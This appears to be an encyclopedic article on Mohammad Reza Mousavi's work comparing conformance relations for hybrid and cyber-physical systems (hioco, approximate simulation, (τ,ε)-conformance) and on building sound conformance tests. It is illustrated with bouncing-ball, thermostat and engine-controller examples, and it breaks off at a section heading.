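# Mohammad Reza Mousavi on conformance notions for cyber-physical and hybrid systems

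## What it means for a physical system to conform to its model

A conformance notion is a mathematical condition under which a built system counts as correct with respect to its model. For much ordinary software, the condition can require exact agreement, so a program that should print 7 but prints 8 is wrong. Exact agreement is too strict for cyber-physical systems, in which computers measure and control a physical process. The output of an engine controller, for example, never exactly equals the output of its model. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, attribute the difference to limited computing precision, drifting clocks, cheap components and environmental conditions that nobody modelled. The outputs differ in timing as well as value, and a tester needs a rule for telling harmless differences from faults.

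Mohammad Reza Mousavi is a professor of software engineering. He took his doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology and joined King's College London in 2021, according to the university's *Professor Mohammad Reza Mousavi*. Since 2014, he and his co-authors have compared the rules others had proposed for deciding whether a physical system conforms to its model, built tests on those rules and extended them to vehicles.

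Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why checking the finished product against its requirements is not enough. A component from another company may come with too little information about its workings for a formal check, some requirements exist only as plain-language test plans, and a complex system does a great deal that no requirement covers. Comparing the product with its model checks that additional behaviour too. However, the verdict is only as good as the model, because an implementation that faithfully copies a wrong model still conforms to it.

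### The bouncing ball

A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines continuous change with sudden discrete jumps. The running example of Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha (2014), in *Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, is a ball that bounces on a floor. The ball has a height h and a vertical velocity v, and between bounces they obey

dh/dt = v

dv/dt = −g − a

Here g is the gravity constant and a is the downward acceleration from an outside force on the ball. This force is the system's input, and the height is an output that a tester can observe. The equations stop applying when h = 0 and v ≤ 0. The state then jumps, which means that the height stays 0 while the velocity changes instantly from v to −ρv, where ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.8, a ball that hits the floor at 4 metres per second leaves it at 3.2.

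The ball's motion can be recorded as a continuous curve or as a series of samples. A trajectory gives the values of the variables as a function of time, so each arc between two bounces is a trajectory, and a sequence of such arcs is a trace. A timed state sequence is a finite list of sampled values with their times. Mohaqeqi and colleagues start the ball at height 5 with an upward velocity of 2 and no outside force, and list its height at times 0 to 6 as 5, 6.55, 7.1, 6.65, 5.2, 2.75 and 0.19. (The numbers fit a gravity constant of about 1, not 9.8.) Each time in the list is a pair of the clock reading and the number of jumps so far. The last sample has the time (6, 1) because the ball has bounced once by then.

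Many controlled systems have the same structure. In a room with a thermostat, the temperature follows one differential equation while the heater is on and another while it is off. The switch between them is the jump, and an open window acts as an input.

### Testing for conformance

Conformance testing checks an implementation against its specification. In the 2017 handbook chapter *Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Aerts, Reniers and Mousavi call the more abstract of the two things being compared the specification and the more concrete one the implementation. The implementation may be a finished device or a more detailed model. A program uses the specification to generate inputs and the outputs allowed for them. The tester feeds the inputs to the implementation, records its outputs, and compares them with the allowed ones. For the ball, a test case would fix a starting height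 and velocity and a force over time, and the expected output would be a height curve.

The comparison needs a conformance relation, the mathematical condition that defines which implementations are correct for a given specification. The relation covers everything the two systems could do, whereas a test suite samples only some of it. A test suite is sound if it never fails a conforming system, and exhaustive (some authors write "complete") if every non-conforming system fails at least one of its tests. Neither property is enough alone, since an empty suite is sound and a suite that fails every system is exhaustive. Exhaustiveness is harder to achieve because it usually takes an unbounded number of tests, as Aerts and colleagues note.

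A conformance relation holds between two models, but a physical implementation, such as a rubber ball, is not a model. The theory therefore rests on what its users call the test assumption, which is that some model describes the implementation's behaviour, even if nobody knows that model. This is weaker than it sounds, because the tester never has to write the model down. The assumption can still fail when a theory covers only deterministic models. If a ball responds differently to the same push on different days, no deterministic model describes it, and the theory does not apply.

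By 2014 researchers had three main conformance relations for hybrid systems, which came from different traditions and make different assumptions about the models they compare.

### hioco: exact agreement

One of the three, hybrid input-output conformance (hioco), comes from computer science. Jan Tretmans had defined a conformance relation for systems with discrete inputs and outputs, other researchers had added time, and van Osch (2006) extended it to hybrid systems in *Hybrid input-output conformance and test generation*. The models in hioco are transition systems, which move from state to state either by a discrete action, such as a command to a robot arm, or along a trajectory.

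In the formulation that Khakpour and Mousavi, in *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave in 2015, the implementation I must be input-enabled, which means that it has a defined response to every input. It conforms to the specification S if two conditions hold for every trace α of S:

out(I after α) ⊆ out(S after α)

infilter(traj(I after α), traj(S after α)) ⊆ traj(S after α)

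"I after α" is the set of states the implementation may be in after the trace α. The first line requires that the specification can produce every discrete output that the implementation can produce at that point. (The outputs include a special symbol for states in which time can pass.) The second line applies to trajectories. The operator infilter keeps only those trajectories of the implementation whose inputs also occur in some trajectory of the specification, and each of these must be a trajectory of the specification. The filter lets a designer leave parts of the behaviour open, because an implementation may behave in any way on inputs that the specification does not cover.

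These conditions allow no tolerance. If the specification sets ρ at 0.8, a real ball with a ρ of 0.79, or even 0.7999, fails after its first bounce. Since hioco allows specifications with several permitted behaviours, a designer can loosen this one by letting ρ take any value between 0.75 and 0.85. But then the model has to cover every acceptable deviation, including measurement error.

The purpose of hioco was automatic testing with a mathematical guarantee. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, *Automated model-based testing of hybrid systems*, van Osch proved a class of hybrid tests sound and exhaustive for the relation, adapted the theory to sampled signals and built a prototype tool. He used it to test the software that controls the vacuum in a wafer stepper, a chip-making machine. The software received pressure samples and sent commands to pumps and valves. The tests found a fault that field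 use, simulation of the controller with a hardware model, and a model checker had all missed. Exact comparison probably caused little difficulty here because the outputs were discrete commands, and a command to open a valve either matches the specification or does not. Exact comparison is harder for continuous quantities such as height or temperature.

### Approximate simulation: staying close

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, called exact relations restrictive and not robust for systems that interact with the physical world. They started from simulation, a standard relation in computer science in which one system can match every step of another while producing identical observations. Their approximate simulation requires only that the observations start and remain close.

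The definition works on pairs of states. Take a state q₁ of the first system and a state q₂ of the second. The pair may belong to the relation only if

- the observations in q₁ and q₂ differ by at most δ, and
- for every step from q₁ to some q₁′ there is a step with the same label from q₂ to some q₂′, such that q₁′ and q₂′ again form a pair in the relation.

The second system approximately simulates the first if each starting state of the first is matched by a starting state of the second. When δ = 0, this is ordinary simulation. For a continuous system, the label on a step is its duration, so the definition compares the two systems at equal times.

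Girard and Pappas wanted the relation for safety verification, which checks whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state. This calculation is often infeasible for a large model, but a much smaller model can be checked instead if it approximately simulates the large one. With δ = 0.5, if the small model's ball never rises above 9 metres, the large model's ball never rises above 9.5 and so cannot hit a ceiling at 10 metres. The relation combines a notion from computer science with the distances and error bounds of control theory, and Girard and Pappas accordingly subtitled a later overview, *Approximate Bisimulation*, "A Bridge Between Computer Science and Control Theory".

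*Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems* (Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues, 2009) added a second tolerance by putting a distance on the labels as well. When labels are durations, a step of 2.0 seconds in one system can then match a step of 2.1 seconds in the other. Khakpour and Mousavi use this version, which tolerates differences in both value and time, with ε as the bound on observations and τ as the bound on labels. But showing that two systems conform in this sense requires pairing up their internal states, which the tester of an industrial product may not know at all.

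### (τ,ε)-conformance: close in time and in value

The third relation comes from control engineering. Abbas and colleagues, at Arizona State University and Toyota's technical centre, had in mind car makers who develop a series of deterministic models, each more detailed than the last, and want to know how much successive versions differ. Their main example is a controller that keeps the ratio of air to fuel in an engine near its ideal value. One version contains look-up tables, and the other replaces them with polynomials to make mathematical analysis possible. The designer expects a small error in the output and a small delay, and has a limit in mind for each.

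The relation needs only the recorded outputs. Let the first output have the values yᵢ at times tᵢ and the second the values y′ₖ at times t′ₖ, and let T be the length of the test. The two outputs are (τ,ε)-close if both of the following hold:

1. For every i with tᵢ ≤ T there is a k with t′ₖ ≤ T such that |tᵢ − t′ₖ| ≤ τ and ‖yᵢ − y′ₖ‖ ≤ ε.
2. For every k with t′ₖ ≤ T there is an i with tᵢ ≤ T such that |t′ₖ − tᵢ| ≤ τ and ‖y′ₖ − yᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

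Two outputs are close if every sample of either one has a partner in the other that is at most τ away in time and at most ε away in value. Two systems are (τ,ε)-conformant if their outputs are close for every initial condition and every input. Both directions are necessary. If the specification's output stays at 0 and the implementation's output is 0 except for one sample with value 5, the first condition holds as long as τ covers the gap between neighbouring samples, because each sample of the specification has a partner. The second condition fails if ε is less than 5, because the implementation's nonzero sample has no partner.

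This is Khakpour and Mousavi's version. The original, by Abbas and colleagues, has < where the formula above has ≤, and it also requires partner samples to come after the same number of jumps. This requirement makes the relation sensitive to Zeno behaviour, in which a model makes infinitely many jumps in a finite time. The ideal bouncing ball does this once the outside force is gone, because each flight lasts only ρ times as long as the one before. Khakpour and Mousavi found the requirement too strong and dropped it.

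Whether an implementation passes can depend on the test length T. Aerts and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at roughly 20 to 25 degrees, with a band of tolerance around the specified temperature curve. The implementation stays inside the band for about 6.4 time units and then leaves it repeatedly, so it would have passed a test of 6 units.

Abbas and colleagues present their relation as universal, arguing that it implies most of the special-purpose criteria that engineers use. They concede that this makes it strict, so two systems can fail it and still satisfy a weaker criterion that is good enough for the job. The engineer must also choose τ and ε. But the relation requires very little knowledge of the implementation, and Aerts, Mousavi and Reniers (2015), in *A Tool Prototype for Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, built their first test tool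 around a modified form of it.

The bouncing ball shows why a tolerance in value is not enough. If two otherwise identical balls reach the floor a hundredth of a second apart, then during that interval one is rising at 3.2 metres per second while the other is still falling at 4, so their velocities differ by 7.2. No sensible ε would cover that difference, even though the balls behave almost identically.

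A step from 0 to 1 has the same feature and is easier to calculate with. In this example, two outputs have a sample every 0.1 seconds. The first steps up at 2.0 seconds and the second at 2.3. With ε = 0.05, a 0 can only pair with a 0 and a 1 only with a 1. The last two columns give the distance in time from each sample to its nearest possible partner.

| Time (s) | First output | Second output | From first to nearest partner in second (s) | From second to nearest partner in first (s) |
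|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest distance in either direction is 0.3 seconds, so the outputs are close for τ = 0.3. They are not close for τ = 0.2, because the first output's sample at 2.0 and the second output's sample at 2.2 have no match in the other output. (With the strict inequalities of the original definition, τ would have to be slightly more than 0.3.) Compared at equal times, the outputs differ by 1 at the samples at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. If the specification allows only the first output, the second does not conform under hioco. Approximate simulation in its original form, with equal durations, would need a tolerance of 1, the full height of the step.

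For a fixed τ, the smallest ε for which two systems conform is their conformance degree. If the two systems produced only these outputs, the degree would be 1 at τ = 0.2 and 0 at τ = 0.3, and no τ would give a value in between. With smoother signals, an engineer can trade one tolerance against the other. If both outputs rose steadily from 0 to 1 over one second, again 0.3 seconds apart, the degree at τ = 0.2 would be only 0.1.

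## 2014 to 2016: comparing the definitions and trying to join them

When Abbas and colleagues presented (τ,ε)-conformance, they remarked that hioco, which compares outputs exactly, is the case in which τ and ε are both 0. Mohaqeqi and colleagues set out to prove this in 2014 and found that the two relations also differ in the kinds of model they apply to. The claim holds only for systems in which those differences do not matter.

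### The equivalence theorem of 2014

The models in hioco can contain discrete actions, leave some responses open and permit several behaviours for the same input. (τ,ε)-conformance treats a system as a function that turns a starting condition and a list of input samples into one list of output samples. To make the two comparable, Mohaqeqi and colleagues assumed the following about both the specification and the implementation:

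- A1: There are no visible discrete actions. Every jump is internal, so a tester notices it only through its effect on the variables.
- A2: The models are input-enabled.
- A3: There is only one initial condition.
- A4: The models are deterministic.
- A5: If two continuous inputs have the same samples, they lead to the same output.

A1, A2 and A4 remove features from hioco's models, and A3 removes the choice of starting conditions that the sampled models allow. A5 restricts how the system itself may respond to its input, and it is much stronger than it looks. Mohaqeqi and colleagues do not check it against their own running example, but the ball's equations imply that a freely pushed ball violates it. Suppose the samples fall at whole time units and someone pushes the ball down with an acceleration of 2 from time 1.4 to time 1.5. The input is 0 at every sample, as it would be with no push.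 But the push lowers the velocity by 0.2, so by time 3 the ball is 0.31 lower than it would have been without the push, even though the two inputs have the same samples.

A5 does hold for a digital controller that reads its input only at the sampling instants, and for a ball if the outside force can change only at those instants. For a physical system that responds to its input continuously, the theorem applies only if the tester restricts the inputs in a similar way.

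The relations also differ in direction. (τ,ε)-conformance is symmetric, but hioco lets the implementation do less than the specification permits. If a specification lets the ball leave the floor at any of several speeds, an implementation that always uses one of those speeds conforms to it, but the specification does not conform to the implementation. Mohaqeqi and colleagues therefore used the symmetric version of hioco, which holds when each system conforms to the other. They proved that, under A1 to A5, two systems conform in this version if and only if they are (0,0)-conformant.

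The proof starts from hybrid automata, a common notation for hybrid systems that lists a system's modes, the equations that hold in each mode and the conditions for jumping between them. A solution of a hybrid automaton is a complete record of one run. It gives the mode and the values of all variables at every time. Mohaqeqi and colleagues show that both relations are equivalent to the same condition on solutions:

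for every solution s of S and every solution s′ of I, if s and s′ have the same inputs, they have the same outputs.

For hioco, they cut each solution at its jumps to get a trace. Joining the pieces recovers the solution, so solutions and traces correspond one to one. An induction on the number of pieces then shows that the symmetric version of hioco holds exactly when the two systems have the same traces.

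For the sampled relation, one direction is immediate, because systems with the same solutions produce the same lists of samples. For the other direction, suppose two solutions have the same inputs but different outputs. The outputs must differ at some instant, and a list of samples that includes this instant shows the difference. The translation into samples depends on A5, because otherwise one list of input samples could correspond to several outputs and the sampled system would not be a function.

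So the remark by Abbas and colleagues holds only for a narrow class of systems. Mohaqeqi and colleagues concluded that hioco suits early specifications that leave decisions open, while the sampled relation suits detailed models that settle every decision. An ideal relation would need none of the five assumptions and would combine hioco's richer models with the tolerances of (τ,ε)-conformance.

### Adding approximate simulation

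A year later Khakpour and Mousavi brought approximate simulation into the comparison. Each of the three relations has its own kind of model:

| | hioco | Approximate simulation | (τ,ε)-conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hybrid labelled transition system | Metric transition system | Hybrid-timed state sequence system |
| Several behaviours for one input | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Time | Continuous | Continuous or sampled | Sampled |
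| Discrete actions | Explicit | Expressed as inputs | Only through extra variables |
| Response to every input | Optional | Optional | Required |

Metric transition systems are the most abstract of the three, and Khakpour and Mousavi translated the other two into them. They did not translate directly between hioco's models and the sampled ones, but they cite the 2014 study as a related attempt.

In the translation from hioco's models, each new state records the old state, the input trajectory that led to it and the current values of the variables. Two states are infinitely far apart if their input trajectories differ, so a finite tolerance never pairs responses to different inputs. In the translation from sampled models, a state records the starting condition, the full lists of input and output samples, and the current position in the output list. A step moves forwards or backwards to another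 sample of the same output, and its label is the time between the two samples.

The first result is that I conforms to S under hioco if and only if the translation of S approximately simulates the translation of I with both tolerances at 0. It holds for models that are deterministic, input-enabled and "concrete", meaning they make no internal steps. It improves on the 2014 theorem by keeping discrete actions, continuous time and the one-way version of hioco, and by needing nothing like A5. But the ban on internal steps is new. The 2014 study treated the ball's bounces as internal, so the 2015 theorem does not cover a ball modelled that way. Khakpour and Mousavi call their assumptions very restrictive. They expected that later proofs could drop the concreteness and determinism assumptions, whereas models that leave some inputs undefined would need a different kind of simulation.

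The second result connects (τ,ε)-conformance with approximate bisimulation, the two-way version of approximate simulation, in which each system can match the other's steps. If two sampled systems are (τ,ε)-conformant, their translations are approximately bisimilar with tolerances 2τ and ε. Conversely, if the translations are approximately bisimilar with tolerances τ and ε, the systems are (2τ,ε)-conformant.

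The doubling arises because a sample's partner may come either earlier or later. If τ is 0.3, the first system's samples at 2.0 and 5.0 may have partners at 2.3 and 4.7 in the second, each 0.3 away. But bisimulation compares the lengths of the steps between samples, which are 3.0 and 2.4, a difference of 0.6. In the other direction, a first pair of samples may already be 0.3 apart, and the next step may add another 0.3. Applying both theorems in turn would stretch a τ of 0.3 to 1.2, so they do not show that the two relations are equivalent for a given τ. Doubling leaves τ unchanged only when τ is 0.

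*Towards composition of conformant systems* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proved a related result without doubling. If one system approximately simulates another, in the version by Julius and colleagues that tolerates timing differences, then the two also conform with the same τ and ε. The proof assumes that if the individual steps of two runs are within τ of each other, the whole runs are too. Plain durations do not satisfy this assumption, since two steps that each last 0.1 seconds too long add up to a delay of 0.2 seconds.

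### What all three relations lack

Khakpour and Mousavi ended with a list of problems that an ideal conformance relation would have to solve. Practical models are usually partial, in that they do not define a response to every input in every state or show the value of every variable. An implementation also tends to have many more variables than its specification, so a tester needs a rule for relating the two sets. Hioco handles only undefined responses to inputs, and (τ,ε)-conformance handles none of these problems.

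Nondeterminism is a similar problem. An early model leaves many choices open because nobody has made them yet or because they do not matter, but (τ,ε)-conformance does not allow for open choices. If a theory does allow for them, testing becomes computationally much harder, because the tester must track every state the system might be in.

Conformance is also not transitive, which matters to an engineer who refines a model in several stages and checks each stage only against the one before. If ε = 1 and three systems have constant outputs of 20.0, 20.8 and 21.6 degrees, the second conforms to the first and the third to the second, since each difference is 0.8. But the third does not conform to the first, because they differ by 1.6, and no choice of τ helps when the outputs never change. For hioco, transitivity fails because models can be partial. If the middle model leaves the effect of an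 open window undefined, the next system can respond to an open window in any way and still pass that part of the check.

Khakpour and Mousavi were also dissatisfied with the jump count that Abbas and colleagues use to detect Zeno behaviour (infinitely many jumps in a finite time). They call it somewhat ad hoc because they think a jump should matter only through its observable effects. But they had no replacement, and without the count their own version cannot reliably separate a model with Zeno behaviour from one without it. A single ε also applies to all variables, even if one is a temperature and another a pressure, so they suggest a separate tolerance for each. They also wanted a compositional relation, so that a system built from conforming parts would itself conform.

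### The combined relation of 2016

Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016), in *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata*, took up the proposal to join hioco and (τ,ε)-conformance. Hybrid I/O automata are hybrid automata whose actions and external variables are divided into inputs and outputs. The new relation keeps the definition of (τ,ε)-closeness and turns each discrete action into an additional variable. This variable is ∞ at the instant when the action occurs and 0 at all other times. The distance between two sets of values is then

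- ∞, if some variable is ∞ in one set and not in the other
- the ordinary Euclidean distance, otherwise (with ∞ − ∞ counted as 0).

Since ε is always finite, an action can match only the same action, but the match may occur up to τ earlier or later.

Their example compares two thermostats that produce nearly the same temperatures. The first sends the action OFF at time 2, and the second never sends it. With τ = 0.8 and ε = 1, the two conform under the relation of Abbas and colleagues, which ignores actions. Under the new relation they do not conform for any τ or ε, because the second thermostat has no action that matches the OFF.

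Mohaqeqi and Mousavi then replaced transitivity with a weaker property they call semi-transitivity. If H₂ conforms to H₁ with tolerances (τ₁,ε₁), and H₃ conforms to H₂ with (τ₂,ε₂), then H₃ conforms to H₁ with (τ₁+τ₂, ε₁+ε₂). For the temperatures above, this guarantees that the outer two conform with ε = 2, while their true difference is 1.6. An engineer can therefore plan a chain of refinements by adding up the time tolerances and the ε values of its stages. For example, ten stages with an ε of 0.1 each give a total ε of 1.

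The proof matches each point of the first output to a partner in the second, matches that partner to one in the third, and adds the distances. It has a small gap because the 2016 definition allows the partner in the second output to come shortly after the end of the test, where it is not guaranteed a partner in the third. Khakpour and Mousavi's version avoids this by requiring both partners to lie within the test.

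The new relation only partly combines the two older ones. It adds actions, which A1 had excluded, but partial specifications remain impossible because every hybrid I/O automaton must respond to every input. The treatment of nondeterminism is also unsettled. The definition requires each behaviour of the specification to have a match in the implementation, so an implementation could add a wrong behaviour and still conform. The proof of semi-transitivity instead matches each behaviour of the implementation to one in the specification. The two directions are equivalent for deterministic systems, and Mohaqeqi and Mousavi expected the extension to nondeterministic ones to be straightforward, but they did not carry it out. They also left open whether the new relation agrees with hioco and with (τ,ε)-conformance on the models those relations already cover, and they left test generation and composition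 for later work.

### Building systems from conforming parts

Abbas and Fainekos had already begun to study composition, asking what happens when an engineer replaces the controller in a feedback loop with one that conforms to it. The new controller's commands differ slightly, which changes the response of the machine it controls, and that response is the controller's next input. The new controller then receives different inputs from those the old one would have received, but conformance compares systems only for equal inputs. Small differences could therefore grow with each pass round the loop.

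Their theorem gives conditions under which the whole loop still conforms. It uses a simulation function, which gives each pair of states of two systems an upper limit on how far apart the outputs are now and will be later, as long as the second system keeps matching the steps of the first as well as it can. Given one such function for the two controllers and another for the two machines, the larger of the two values can serve as a simulation function for the loops. In a loop, each part can take only some of the steps it could take alone, so the main condition is that the new loop keeps enough steps to match the old one. If all the conditions hold, the ε of the loop is no more than the larger ε of its parts.

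Abbas and Fainekos acknowledge that some of the conditions are hard to check. They offer a simpler test, but it assumes the worst case throughout and may rule out loops that do conform. The theorem shows that composition is possible in principle, but it does not give engineers a ready method for a particular controller.

### An outside survey

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues surveyed the field independently of Mousavi and his co-authors in *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). The manuscript had appeared the year before in Rausch and Oehlerking's *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (2018), a project report from the engineering company Bosch. The survey sorts the known relations into five classes: trace conformance, which includes hioco; approximate trace conformance, which includes (τ,ε)-conformance; simulation; approximate simulation; and reachset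 conformance. Reachset conformance requires that the model can reach every output value the implementation can reach at the same time.

The survey supports Khakpour and Mousavi's first theorem with a different result. For deterministic systems with one initial state, simulation, trace conformance and reachset conformance coincide. For nondeterministic systems they can differ, and the 2018 manuscript gives an example with two models. Each outputs a chain of half-waves that go either up or down. One model fixes the direction of the next half-wave in advance, while the other leaves it open until the last moment. Both can produce the same curves, so each is trace conformant to the other. But the model that fixes the direction early cannot simulate the other, because it has already ruled out one of the two directions. Any attempt to extend the 2015 theorem to nondeterministic systems has to deal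 with such cases.

On other points the survey is less careful than the papers it covers. It repeats that (τ,ε)-conformance with zero tolerances is equivalent to hioco but omits A1 to A5, and it reports the link with approximate simulation but omits the doubling of τ. Khakpour and Mousavi regard partial models as normal and want a theory for them, while Roehm and colleagues write in the survey that engineers will typically see a model with undefined responses as defective. The survey excludes Zeno behaviour on the grounds that nobody can observe it in a physical system. That is reasonable for testing a device, but it does not help someone who wants to find out whether a model has this flaw.

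According to the manuscript, (τ,ε)-closeness also does not preserve the order of events, because two neighbouring samples can be matched to samples in the opposite order. The 2016 relation inherits this problem, which can be serious for discrete actions. If a specification starts a pump and then opens a valve, an implementation that opens the valve first can still conform, provided the two commands are no more than τ apart and the continuous outputs stay close. Relations that keep events in order, such as Skorokhod conformance, are harder to check because the tester can no longer judge each instant separately.

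Rausch and Oehlerking prefer to handle tolerance by keeping the relation exact and putting the uncertainty into the model, for example by adding an unknown error to its equations and enlarging the range of that error until the model covers every measurement. In their view, a limit on the distance between two signals gives either no guarantee for verification or a very conservative one. Their approach needs nondeterministic models, which (τ,ε)-conformance in its original form excludes. The published test method for reachset conformance also requires a specification whose equations are known and simple enough for a program to compute everything it can reach, whereas (τ,ε)-conformance needs only recorded outputs.

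## 2015 to 2020: turning the definition into tests, and what a verdict proves

Mousavi and his co-authors based their tests on (τ,ε)-conformance. Since a tester can apply only some inputs and record outputs only at some instants, a verdict may be wrong about whether the relation holds.

### The Matlab tool

Aerts and colleagues wrote their 2015 tool in Matlab. It reads a specification in Acumen, a language for modelling hybrid systems, and begins by choosing inputs. Abbas and colleagues had assumed that a system accepts every input at every moment, but in an Acumen model the permitted inputs can depend on the current mode. Inputs are also unreliable close to a change of mode, because an implementation that runs slightly early may already have switched when the input arrives. The tool therefore accepts an input sample only if the specification has a run in which, at some time t,

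- the input has the sampled value,
- the system stays in the same mode from t − τ to t + τ, and
- for every ε′ up to ε, there is a time during the same stay in that mode when the outputs differ by ε′ from their values at t.

Aerts and colleagues call such test cases "sound and robust". "Sound" here means only that the specification permits the inputs. It does not guarantee that a conforming system passes. The condition on values can also hold when a sample is close to a switch. If a thermostat heats a room from 5 to 18 degrees and then switches off, a sample at 17.9 degrees is only 0.1 degrees from the switch, but it meets the condition for ε = 3 because the temperature has just passed through every value from 14.9 to 17.9. In such cases only the condition on time keeps the inputs away from the boundary.

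To run a test, Matlab starts the Acumen simulator with a model of the implementation and exchanges data with it at every time step. The tool then checks the two outputs for (τ,ε)-closeness, ignoring jump counts. If a sample has no partner, the tool plots both curves and draws a box around that sample to show the tolerances. It also calculates the conformance degree for the chosen τ.

Aerts and colleagues tried the tool on several textbook systems and reported one experiment in detail, on a DC-DC boost converter. This circuit raises a voltage using an inductor, a capacitor, a switch and a diode. The model has four modes, which depend on the switch's position and whether the diode conducts, and its input is the load resistance. With τ = 0.00001 and ε = 7, the tool found that the implementation's output power did not conform.

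The two curves diverged visibly, so the verdict was no surprise, and Aerts and colleagues do not trace its cause. The cause could be numerical, since the implementation was itself a simulation. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, found that two models that differ only in the solver for their equations can deviate enough to violate a requirement on how fast the output settles. A simulated implementation also avoids the problem of applying inputs and taking readings at exact times, which Aerts and colleagues list as a challenge in their handbook chapter. The tool also requires that the conditions for a jump not depend on time and that the conditions for staying in a mode be ranges of input values.

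### Why a correct system can fail

Samples can differ even when the curves behind them are identical. For example, if an output rises steadily by 10 units per second, sampling it at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds gives 0, 1 and 2, while sampling it at 0.05 and 0.15 seconds gives 0.5 and 1.5. With τ = 0.06, a sample from one set can be paired only with a sample 0.05 seconds away in the other, and their values differ by 0.5. This is more than a tolerance of ε = 0.2 allows, so the comparison fails even though both sets come from the same output.

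Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, in *Sound Test-Suites for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), analysed this problem for a test that samples both systems at the same instants. The ramp example fits that setting if the implementation runs 0.05 seconds late. Apart from the very start and end of the test, it conforms at τ = 0.06 even with ε = 0. But at each sampling instant its value is 0.5 units too low, and the neighbouring samples are 0.1 seconds away, which is more than τ allows.

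Their example is a thermostat whose temperature peaks at 18 degrees at time 2. The implementation produces the same curve 0.2 seconds later and 4 degrees higher, so it conforms at τ = 1 and ε = 4. Its peak of 22 degrees at time 2.2 can only be matched with the specification's peak at time 2. If the tester samples every 0.03 seconds and one sample falls at 2.2, none falls at 2, so the implementation fails the test.

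No sampling period is short enough to rule this out. If the specification's output has a distinct peak, one can always construct a conforming implementation that fails, by raising the curve by ε and delaying it so that its partner points fall between samples. (The 2016 theorem asserts this for every test suite, which is too strong, because an empty suite fails nothing. The 2018 version asserts it for at least one suite.)

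Mohaqeqi and Mousavi's remedy is to add a margin to ε. For a sampling period p and a specification with output y, the margin is

Δp is the largest value of max y − min y on the interval from t − p/2 to t + p/2, taken over all times t in the test.

Δp is the most that the specification's output can vary within one sampling period. They proved that if the tester keeps τ but raises the tolerance on values from ε to at least ε + Δp, no conforming implementation fails.

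To see why, take a sample of a conforming implementation, recorded at time t. Conformance guarantees that the specification's continuous curve has a point within τ of t in time and within ε of the sample in value. The tester may not have sampled that point, but t is itself a sampling instant, so there is a sampled point at most p seconds away in the direction of t. The specification changes by at most Δp between the two points, so the sampled one is a valid partner under the wider limit.

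For the ramp, Δp is 1, so the limit rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and the late copy passes. But some faulty systems now pass too. For example, an implementation that is always 1 unit too high passes under the limit of 1.2, although it does not conform, because a shift of 0.06 seconds makes up only 0.6 of the difference and leaves 0.4. Sampling every 0.01 seconds lowers the limit to 0.3, and the test then detects the fault.

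Faster sampling does not help if the output jumps. The bouncing ball's velocity changes by 7.2 metres per second at the instant of a bounce, so Δp is at least 7.2 for any sampling period. The whole test uses one margin, so the limit is just as wide while the ball is in the air.

### Calculating the margin

To apply the theorem, a tester has to know Δp or an upper bound on it. *Sound Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), by Araujo, Carvalho, Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and colleagues, obtains a bound by reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every value a model can reach during a given time interval. Exact regions can be computed only for restricted kinds of system, so the calculation uses somewhat larger ones. The resulting margin may be larger than necessary, but it still prevents false failures. The team extended the 2015 tool to call CORA, a Matlab toolbox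 for reachability analysis, and to add the margin to ε automatically. The user has to write the specification a second time in CORA's format.

The published algorithm may compute too small a margin because it considers only intervals centred on sampling instants, whereas Δp covers intervals centred on any instant. If an output climbs steadily by 1 between two samples and is otherwise level, each interval around a sample contains only half of the climb. The computed margin could then be 0.5 instead of 1, unless the enlarged regions make up the difference.

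Araujo and colleagues tested the method on two systems. The thermostat implementation ran 0.1 seconds early and 3 degrees too low. The other system was a controller that sets the amount of fuel for a car engine, with separate modes for starting, normal driving, high power and sensor failure. Its implementation ran 0.5 seconds late. Both implementations conform by construction, so every failure in this table is false:

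| System | Sampling period (s) | τ (s) | ε | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 | none | pass |
| Thermostat | 0.03 | 0.1 | 3 | none | fail |
| Thermostat | 0.03 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.984 | pass |
| Fuel controller | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 | none | fail |
| Fuel controller | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.153 | pass |

In the failed thermostat test, the specification peaked at 18.049 degrees at time 2.04. The implementation's matching peak came at 1.94, between two samples. The best available sample, at 1.95, was 14.448 degrees, which is 3.601 below the specification's peak. That difference exceeds the limit of 3 but not the widened limit of 3.984.

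The sample without a partner belonged to the specification here, but the theorem covers only the implementation's samples. Finding partners for the specification's samples requires a bound on how much the implementation can change between samples. The specification's margin was enough in this case because the implementation was a shifted copy of the specification and so changes equally fast.

A third thermostat implementation was faulty and failed even with the margin. At τ = 0.1 it needed an ε of 3.602 to pass, presumably before the tool added the margin, and at ε = 3 it needed a τ of 1.5. Calculating the margin took only 7.1 seconds for the thermostat and 10.2 seconds for the fuel controller, even with a sampling period of 0.01 seconds. The experiments confirm that the margin removes false failures, but they included only one faulty implementation, so they give little evidence of how well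 the tests detect real faults.

The position paper *A Process for Sound Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues, turned the method into a procedure. The engineer chooses a sampling rate, then τ and ε, and calculates the margin. If the margin is too large to be useful, the engineer samples faster, revises the tolerances or varies the sampling rate during the test. Hardware limits how fast the engineer can sample, because test equipment with a slow connection can lose data at high rates.

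### What a pass leaves open

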